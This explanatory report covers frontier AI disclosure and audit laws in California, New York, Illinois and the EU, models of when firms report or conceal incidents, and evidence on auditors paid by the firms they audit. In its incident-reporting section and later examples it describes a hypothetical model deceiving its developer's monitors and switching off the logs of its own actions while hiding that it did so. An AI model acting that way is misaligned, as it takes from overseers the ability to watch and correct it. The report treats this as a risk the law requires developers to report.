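# How the burden of verification affects compliance and evasion in frontier AI audits and disclosure

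## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and who checks it?

Frontier AI developers train the largest general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. For years these companies decided for themselves what to tell the public about the dangers of their models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose some of this information, and from 2028 Illinois will also require them to undergo a yearly outside audit.

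A disclosure regime requires a firm to publish or file information about itself. An audit regime also requires someone other than the firm to examine whether its statements and practices are as claimed or required. Any such examination burdens the firm, and firms respond differently. Some report more truthfully because they expect to be caught if they don't. Others report less, or rearrange their business so that the rule no longer applies to them. Regulators of pollution, tax and securities have dealt with this problem for decades, but the AI laws are so new that most of their provisions have not taken effect.

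### Three duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), is the oldest of the American laws. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations are the elementary calculations performed in training, including any later fine-tuning, and their number is a rough measure of a model's scale.

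Such a developer must first publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer will treat a model as dangerous. A developer might write that once a model can guide an untrained person through most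 of the steps of making a pathogen, nobody outside the company will get access until certain safeguards are in place. The developer chooses its own thresholds but must then keep to them, because failing to comply with its own framework is itself a violation.

Incident reporting is a separate duty, and it also binds frontier developers below the revenue line. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

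- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, where death or bodily injury results;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

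If a developer discovers that a model in internal use has been switching off the logs that record its actions and hiding that it did so, and this materially raises catastrophic risk, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights is not by itself a reportable incident if nobody is hurt. The list of reportable incidents is narrow, and deception by a model is the only item on it that can reveal a problem before anyone has been harmed.

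The third duty, submitting to an outside audit, exists so far only in Illinois. If a developer promises in its framework to run a cyberattack test before any new model goes into internal use, an auditor there might ask for the test records and compare their dates with the dates when staff first got access. Such an audit checks whether the developer kept its commitments, not whether they were adequate, so a developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass.

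### The laws side by side

New York's law was originally broader. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, she issued a memorandum criticizing its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments she had agreed with the legislature brought the act into line with California's. She signed them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also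 requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify as its significant further step in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The European rules are part of a much larger statute, the EU AI Act, and cover more models. Mondaq's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* gives the European threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties to test the model, secure it and report serious incidents (Articles 51 to 55).

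The table's New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. California's penalty comes from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and its starting date comes from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Illinois deadlines come from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the Illinois penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

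| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only where revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations |
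| Filings | Framework; report on each new model; incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, plus audit results | Technical documentation; notice of crossing the threshold; serious-incident reports |
| Deadlines | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Internal-use summaries: every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent. Ownership statement: every two years | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent. Audit: yearly | Threshold notice: two weeks. Serious incidents: without undue delay |
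| Who verifies | No routine outside check; the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | No routine outside check; an office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports | An independent third party, retained by the developer | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and run its own evaluations |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
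| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

Some of the differences are larger than they look. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so delaying a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the New York office's agreement, but in California it need only specify a reasonable schedule in writing.

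The American fines are small relative to developers' revenue. At the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share shrinks as the developer grows. The European maximum rises with turnover, so a provider with €10 billion a year could owe €300 million. The American maximum applies per violation, and it is unclear how a court would count a year of missing reports. The penalty clauses in California and New York also cover only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must report incidents too, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

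### Who looks behind the documents

In California, generally no one checks what frontier AI developers disclose. The transparency report for each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a developer may lawfully report that none did. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no inspection program to find unreported incidents. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public sees information from them only in an annual report that aggregates the figures and keeps the companies anonymous. The first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

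The disclosure rules rely mainly on the threat of a lawsuit. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and only the Attorney General can sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that New York and Illinois also leave enforcement to their attorneys general and give private citizens no right to sue. The deterrent therefore depends on the attorney general getting information from sources other than the developer's own filings. Whistleblowers are the obvious source, and SB 53 protects employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public.

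Illinois adds a second channel. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers produce themselves to independent verification. The statute also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an "auditee-pays" arrangement that leaves the auditor's independence open to question.

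An earlier version of California's SB 53, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature dropped this requirement before passing the bill. The auditor would have reported on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General within 30 days.

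A year later, California enacted regulation of the auditors. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the same day in September 2026. Neither requires any developer to be audited. The reasoning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier draft, is that the state should be able to identify reliable auditors in case a later law requires audits.

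AB 1405 creates a public registry. From January 1, 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law. The enacted text, which the news organization CalMatters publishes alongside earlier drafts, contains these rules on independence:

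- The auditor may have no financial, business, employment or other relationship with the audited company that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- The auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control system it designed for the company.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is going on.
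- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

Licensed accountants satisfy all of this by following their own profession's standards. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit ended, but the enacted version lifts the bar on the day the work is finished, so an auditor can lawfully finish the report and then apply for a job at the developer. The law directs the auditor to give the report to the audited company, and the section on reports mentions no other recipient. The report must state its limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received.

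AB 1405 may not cover the Illinois audits, even when an auditor carries them out at a developer's offices in San Francisco. Its definition refers only to "state law", but auditors list the California laws they work under on the registration form, which suggests that the drafters had California's rules in mind. In any case, the Illinois audits begin a year before auditors must register in California.

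SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization", which the state will designate as expert in assessing the risks of AI models. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. These must take into account whether the organization is free of the assessed company's control and whether it is paid at market rates, with no part of the fee dependent on the result (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The act expressly allows developers to build or release a model without engaging such an organization. Their incentive to engage one anyway shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. The first version to deal with AI would have given the developer of a certified model a defense against claims for injury or damage. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the act as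 passed treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but state law could indirectly give the auditor promise some force. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, so a company that includes the accord's external auditor in its published framework and then fails to use one would be in breach of California law. The company could avoid a breach by amending the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

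### What a check costs the company

The verification burden on the party being checked consists of expense, demands on staff time, delay, exposure of secrets, and liability for what the check finds. The new laws impose all five, but in very unequal amounts.

The financial burden is the easiest to see. New York will charge large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the act, and in Illinois they will have to pay an auditor. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model to examine a security incident involving OpenAI's systems, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access for free. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that amount would be 0.08% of annual revenue.

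Developers spend staff time on the yearly review of the framework, the report on each new or substantially modified model, and the internal-use summaries. The incident deadlines require a scarcer resource, someone senior enough to decide within 72 hours whether a model's deceptive behavior has "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

Current laws do little to delay releases. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model, and in New York it may not operate a frontier model without a current ownership statement on file. Yearly audits are not tied to releases, so they need not delay them. A rule requiring outside testing before every release would be a greater burden, because it could delay launches and developers compete on release dates.

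The harm from exposing secrets is harder to estimate. California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Redaction keeps secrets from the public but not from auditors, who may have to see unreleased models and security arrangements to do their job. A separate literature covers how much auditors need to see.

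Liability for findings is probably the part of the verification burden most likely to change what a company reports. A registered auditor under AB 1405 must state in writing whether the company has adhered to its internal safety standards, and must keep the supporting papers for at least ten years. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to adhere to its own framework commits a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that volunteers for an audit may therefore be paying for a signed record of its own breach. The state might obtain that record even if it is confidential, because the draft analyzed in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* allowed an auditor to hand over confidential information under an enforceable subpoena or in response to a regulator's official inquiry. The money and staff time that checks require give a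 company reason to want fewer of them. Liability also gives it reason to prefer that a check find nothing, and to avoid optional checks.

### Avoidance, evasion, under-reporting and honest error

Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply. A developer that cuts a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 0.9 × 10^26 has avoided SB 53, though it remains far above the European threshold. The drafters blocked some of the easier methods. Splitting the work into a first run and later fine-tuning does not help, because the law adds the two together, and neither does moving revenue into a sister company, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. The drafters were less able to solve another problem, which is that the developer usually knows its own compute total and outsiders do not. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the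 definitions every year, with the aim of making them verifiable by outsiders.

Evasion means unlawfully hiding or misstating facts that a rule requires a firm to disclose. A developer evades the law if it discovers its model deceiving its monitors, recognizes this as a critical safety incident and does not report it. It also evades the law if it claims in a transparency report to have run a test for bioweapons assistance that it did not run.

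Under-reporting is reporting fewer or milder facts than the rule requires, whether on purpose or because the firm did not look. It overlaps with evasion, but the two are not the same. For example, a developer might run thousands of AI agents internally but review the logs of only a few. Its summary of internal-use risk mentions two minor problems, and everyone who signs it believes it is complete. Nobody has lied, but the state still gets a much milder picture than the truth. This is a problem for laws whose deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, because a company that monitors less will probably discover fewer of them.

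A company that investigates thoroughly and reports everything it finds can still make an honest mistake. A bug in a scoring script might mark a model's correct answers about pathogens as wrong, so that the published report understates what the model can do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both excuse false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But outsiders may be unable to distinguish a bug from a deliberate lie, since both can produce the same low score. An auditor who reruns the test will learn that the score is wrong, but will need other evidence, such as internal messages or the code's history, to learn why.

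## When does a heavier check make a firm report less?

Suppose a developer's staff discover that a model in internal use deceived the company's monitors, and everyone there agrees this is a critical safety incident. The developer knows what the law requires and has to decide whether to comply. Reporting the incident and hiding it both have drawbacks for the developer. A heavier check can increase the drawbacks of either choice, so it can make the developer more or less likely to report.

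### The decision to report

A firm that cares only about money reports the fact when

**b + s < pF + k**

The left side is the cost of reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of concealing:

- *b* is the burden that the report triggers, such as staff time spent on the regulator's questions or a delayed launch;
- *s* is the penalty that the firm still pays after turning itself in;
- *p* is the chance that someone discovers the concealment and the state punishes it;
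- *F* is everything the firm loses in that case;
- *k* is the cost of hiding, which the firm pays whether or not anyone finds out.

This way of thinking about lawbreaking comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He thought offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different things to gain and lose. He meant the argument to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. In 1972, Allingham and Sandmo applied it to income tax and derived the conditions under which a higher penalty or a greater chance of punishment leads a taxpayer to declare more income. Like their taxpayer, who chooses how much to declare, a developer can file a report that makes an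 incident sound milder than it was.

The figures in the following example are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost of reporting (b + s) | Cost of concealing (pF + k) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: b = 0.4, s = 0, p = 0.2, F = 1, k = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Conceals |
| p rises to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Reports |
| F rises to 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Reports |
| b falls to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Reports |
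| The report also delays a launch, at a cost of 20 | 20.40 | 0.25 | Conceals |

At the start, the firm saves $150,000 by not reporting. The state can get the firm to report by catching concealment more often, punishing it more heavily, or making reports less burdensome to file.

The chance *p* is the product of several chances. If auditors examine half of a developer's models, notice a hidden incident half the time when they examine the model involved, and pass on findings that lead to a penalty 80% of the time, then *p* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If the auditors examined every model, *p* would double to 0.4 and the firm would report. A longer questionnaire might cost the firm as much as the wider audit without changing *p*. The firm's decision also depends on what it believes *p* to be, and because the laws are so new, it has almost no enforcement record to judge by.

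In the last row of the table, the firm would report only if *F* exceeded about 100, but the maximum fines in the American laws start at $1 million. More frequent checks would not make the firm report, because hiding the incident would cost it only 1.05 even if the state caught every concealment. The European maximum of 3% of turnover could be large enough for a provider with annual turnover above about €3.5 billion. In other cases, the deterrent would have to come from customers leaving, investors suing or courts awarding damages.

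A delay could plausibly cost $20 million, which is about two weeks' revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Current law seldom imposes such a cost, but a developer might still expect a delay, for example if its own framework commits it to pause after an incident. A law that held up releases while a regulator investigated would make the problem much worse, and its drafters would need to pair it with a far larger *F*.

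### Burdens on reporters and scrutiny of everyone

Now suppose the state introduces a yearly audit that costs every firm 0.3, whether or not it reports anything. This adds the same amount to both sides of the inequality, so the cost doesn't affect the decision. If the audit also raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.4, reporting costs 0.70 and concealing costs 0.75, so the firm reports. Suppose instead that the state investigates only firms that file a report, again at a cost to the firm of 0.3, and *p* stays at 0.2. Reporting now costs 0.70, while concealing still costs 0.25. The firm conceals, and would keep concealing unless *p* rose above 0.65.

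The two checks burden a reporting firm equally but have opposite effects. A check applied only to firms that report discourages reporting, while one applied to all firms encourages it, provided that it makes concealment more likely to be detected.

The Illinois audit will apply to every large developer, whether or not it has reported incidents. California has so far not looked for missing incident reports, so a developer there can avoid follow-up by not reporting. Illinois could create a similar incentive if auditors use past incident reports to decide what to examine closely, because a developer that reported no incidents would then get a lighter audit.

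Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out whom an enforcer should examine when offenders can turn themselves in. In their simplest model, which leaves out *b* and *k*, an offender reports if *s* is no greater than *pF*. The state can therefore set the penalty for self-reporters equal to the expected penalty for offenders who don't report. This deters offending as much as before but leaves the state fewer people to examine. Suppose 20 of 100 firms have broken a rule and the state examines a fifth of all firms, which is 20. Once the 20 offenders report, it examines a fifth of the remaining 80, which is 16. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one.

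Kaplow and Shavell then allowed for offenses of different seriousness. In the best scheme they found, the chance of examination is highest for those who report nothing, lower for those who admit to a minor offense, and zero for those who admit to the worst offense. If the heaviest possible penalty is 10, and firms pay 2 for admitting a serious incident and 1 for admitting a minor one, then under their formula the state examines 20% of firms that report nothing and about 11% of firms that report a minor incident. A firm that hides a serious incident completely expects to lose 0.2 × 10, or 2. If it reports the incident as minor, it pays 1 and has an 11% chance of losing another 9, for an expected total of about 2, so neither lie saves it money. If the state examined only firms that report nothing, a firm with a serious incident could pay less by reporting it as minor.

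The penalty reduction for self-reporting should depend on when the firm comes forward. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the right discount is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of escaping it. If the full penalty *F* is 1 and the chance of being caught *p* is 0.2, the discount is 0.8. If a whistleblower has already spoken to the attorney general and *p* has risen to 0.7, the discount falls to 0.3. A developer that waits until it is about to be exposed should therefore pay more than one that reports at once.

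Leniency seems less effective once *b* is included. In the example at the start, the firm already faces no penalty for reporting and still prefers to hide. The state would have to pay it 0.15 to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell rule out rewards in their main model, and a legislature is unlikely to pay developers for admitting that their models deceived them. Amnesty cannot produce a report in such a case, so the state has to reduce the burden or make concealment less attractive.

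Kaplow and Shavell's scheme is also less suited to safety reports than to reports that only lead to a payment. It leaves the worst self-reported offenders unexamined because, in the model, all that remains is to collect the money. A safety regulator usually also wants to know whether the danger has passed and whether other companies' models might do the same thing. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early notice of a toxic spill can help to limit the damage. A report made for that purpose needs some follow-up, and the practical aim is to keep it short and separate from any decision about penalties or launches.

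Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people fail to report in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small. Some offenders underestimate the risk of punishment or do not realize that they have done anything reportable, like a firm that does not know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxin. Others know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual incentives to report were often weak, because offenders who came forward got only a modest reduction even when punishment was far from certain. The AI laws have a related weakness, because an incident report may also reveal that the developer breached its own framework and so expose it to a fine under SB 53. That exposure is a positive *s*, which gives the developer another reason not to report.

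### Spending money on concealment

Raising the fine is the quickest way for a legislature to change the inequality, since it doesn't require paying for more inspectors. Kaplow and Shavell explain that Becker's argument leads to the highest possible fine and fewer inspections, because the state can lower *p* and raise *F* while keeping *pF* the same. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects offending more than the size of the punishment does. If they are right about AI developers too, a large fine that the state rarely imposes will deter less than a smaller fine imposed more often, even when *pF* is the same.

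Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, raised a different difficulty, which is that offenders can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught. He showed that, because of these costs, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. (Economists in this literature call such spending "avoidance", though it has nothing to do with lawfully staying outside a rule.)

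Suppose the firm in the example could spend a further 0.2 on concealment, perhaps by moving sensitive conversations off company systems, to cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.02. While *F* is 1, the extra spending isn't worthwhile, because careful concealment would cost 0.27 and careless concealment costs 0.25. If the state triples *F* to 3, careless concealment costs 0.65 and careful concealment only 0.31, while reporting still costs 0.40. In the table, this firm reported once *F* reached 3, but with the extra option it keeps hiding the incident and hides it better. The state must now raise *F* above 7.5 to get a report, whereas anything above 1.75 was enough before.

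A higher penalty can increase the number of offenses. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, found that more punishment or enforcement does not necessarily deter crime when offenders can work at not being caught. In an invented example, a developer has ten incidents a year. Five would delay a launch, so it always hides them, and the other five cost 0.2 each to report. It could also spend 2 a year on a general system of secrecy that cuts *p* to 0.02 for all ten. With the fine *F* at 1, the developer does not buy the system, because hiding the five expensive incidents and reporting the five cheap ones costs 2.25 in all, against 2.70 with the system. With *F* at 3, it buys the system, which lowers its total cost from 4.25 to 3.10. Hiding a cheap incident then costs 0.11, less than the 0.2 it costs to report one, so the developer hides those too and the higher fine has reduced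 the number of reports from five to zero.

Most developers would not respond so neatly, and nobody knows how much an AI company must spend to keep information secret. Still, the example suggests that legislators should consider *k* before they increase *F*. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim compared two policies: regulating concealment effort beforehand, for instance with a tax, and punishing it afterwards. They found that regulating it beforehand, where feasible, reduces the incentive to conceal. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to keep logs in a form that staff cannot quietly alter, so that falsifying a log takes more work and leaves more traces.

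### Choosing not to know

Everything so far assumes that the firm knows about the incident, but it may be able to avoid finding out. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to review a sample of its AI agents' logs. The review costs 0.05 and is equally likely to turn up nothing or a reportable incident. A clean result is worth 0.4 because it reassures nervous customers. The other figures are the same as at the start of the first example.

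| Rule | Cost to the firm of a bad finding | Expected gain from looking | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0 | 0.150 | Looks; keeps quiet about an incident |
| Duty to report, p = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.025 | Looks; conceals an incident |
| Duty to report, p = 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.050 | Does not look |

Doubling *p* was enough to get an informed firm to report, but here it makes the firm stop looking for incidents, so the state learns of none under any of the three rules.

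*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes this problem for consumer products. In its model, a firm does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. When disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and suppresses bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test.

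A duty to disclose test results leads fewer firms to test, for two reasons. The firm can no longer hide a bad result, so testing becomes riskier. Buyers also stop treating silence as suspicious, because they assume that a silent firm has no results to disclose, and this makes it easier for a firm not to test. Polinsky and Shavell proved that the public could be better off with or without the duty, depending on the details, and said that they could find no simple description of the conditions that favor one over the other.

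This argument is a good reason to worry about AI disclosure laws but a weak reason to prefer voluntary disclosure. Firms test more under a voluntary rule but still suppress bad results, so the public gains only more good news. That helps shoppers who would otherwise have passed over a safe product. It does not serve the main purpose of the AI laws, which is to produce warnings.

When Polinsky and Shavell add precautions to their model, they also assume that the firm chooses them before it learns the risk, so testing cannot lead it to make the product safer. This matters a great deal for AI, because a developer that finds its agents switching off their logs can act on the problem even if it tells nobody. The public may therefore be safer in the second row of the table than in the third, although the state is equally ignorant in both. A tougher reporting rule can make the public less safe if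 it leads developers who would have tested and lied about the results to stop testing.

Polinsky and Shavell note that the difficulty would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly. In the example, suppose that auditors also check whether the developer reviewed its logs, and that skipping the review carries the same 40% chance of losing 1. Skipping the review now means an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.05 for doing it, so the developer reviews its logs and reports what it finds. An audit that only compares the reports with known incidents would not detect a skipped review.

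But regulating tests well is hard. Polinsky and Shavell cited American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance for 30 minutes, but not for the toxicity of the smoke. The risks of frontier models are much less familiar than those of bicycles, which regulators have had a long time to learn about. SB 53 also leaves developers to describe their own testing in their frameworks, so a developer that fears bad findings has a reason to promise fewer tests.

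It may also be hard to prove what a company knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot reliably certify that a firm has no information about a risk, while the state can sometimes find out the truth by making people testify under oath and hand over documents. If an auditor finds no record of an incident at an AI company, the company may have had no incident, never checked for one, or checked and kept no notes.

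Liability for harm could make the disclosure rule unimportant. Under strict liability, a firm must compensate every injured customer regardless of fault, so customers stop caring how risky the product is. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. Under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing, the original problem remains. Strict liability seems unlikely to solve that problem for catastrophic risk, because the victims may never have bought anything from the developer and the damages could exceed what it can pay.

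### Norms and reputation

Companies do not calculate as coldly as the argument so far assumes. Engineers may report a dangerous model because they think it is right, lawyers may refuse to sign a false statement, and executives may care what other people think of them. These motives change the inequality, but it still applies.

A sense of obligation adds another cost to concealment, *n*, which the firm bears even if nobody finds out. The firm then reports if b + s < pF + k + n. In the first example, an *n* slightly above 0.15 is enough to make the firm report, and plenty of companies would probably forgo $150,000 to stay honest. When reporting delays the launch, *n* has to exceed about 20, and it is much less safe to assume that companies would forgo $20 million for the same reason. Norms may therefore explain a good deal of routine compliance and still fail in the cases that regulators most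 want to hear about.

Reputational damage can add to the cost of either reporting or concealing. If a developer would lose 10 in business once the public learned of its incident, whether from its own report or from being caught, then public reporting costs 10.4. Concealing costs 0.2 × 11 + 0.05, or 2.25, so the firm conceals. If reports are confidential, reporting costs only 0.4 and the firm reports. Fear of reputational damage thus encourages reporting when the regulator keeps reports confidential and discourages it when they are public. California keeps incident reports confidential, which should encourage reporting, though customers and investors then cannot distinguish a candid developer from a secretive one. A firm may still report publicly if the public is forgiving. If it lost only 1 by confessing and 10 by being found out, it would report, because reporting would cost 1.4 and concealing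 2.25.

Norms also affect *p* and *k*, because a company can hide an incident only if someone leaves it out of the summary and everyone who saw the logs keeps quiet. The more of these people would object, the harder it is to keep them quiet and the more likely it is that one of them will go to the attorney general. SB 53's whistleblower protections make this threat more credible without adding to the burden on a developer that reports.

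## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor?

An audit makes concealment riskier only if the auditor reports what it finds. A firm that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it when it dislikes a report, and from 2028 large AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors under the Illinois law. The best evidence on how auditors behave under this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed who chose the auditors and who paid them.

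### An audit market that sold clean reports

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. The experiment covered the second most polluting class, whose plants hired and paid private audit firms. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

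The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator certified each four-person audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and the regulator could void its reports on other plants. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

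Even so, the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the requirement abolished because the regulator wasn't following up on the reports.

The prices suggested that many auditors did not take all the measurements they reported. Most plants in the study made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

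### The experiment

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system as a control group and randomly placed the other 233 under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
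- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

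Late in the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. The auditors of those plants did not know their work might be checked, and the regulator never saw the results. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

The faking was easiest to see in the readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Control auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and placed 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit, so the auditors must have invented many of their figures.

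Across all pollutants, back-checks at the control plants found 55.7% of readings within the limit. Auditors reported 84.5% within the limit, so they falsely reported compliance for 28.8% of readings. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about four-fifths. They also cut the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70%, from 0.304 standard deviations. For organic waste in water, an understatement of that original size would be about 62 milligrams per liter, twice the legal limit.

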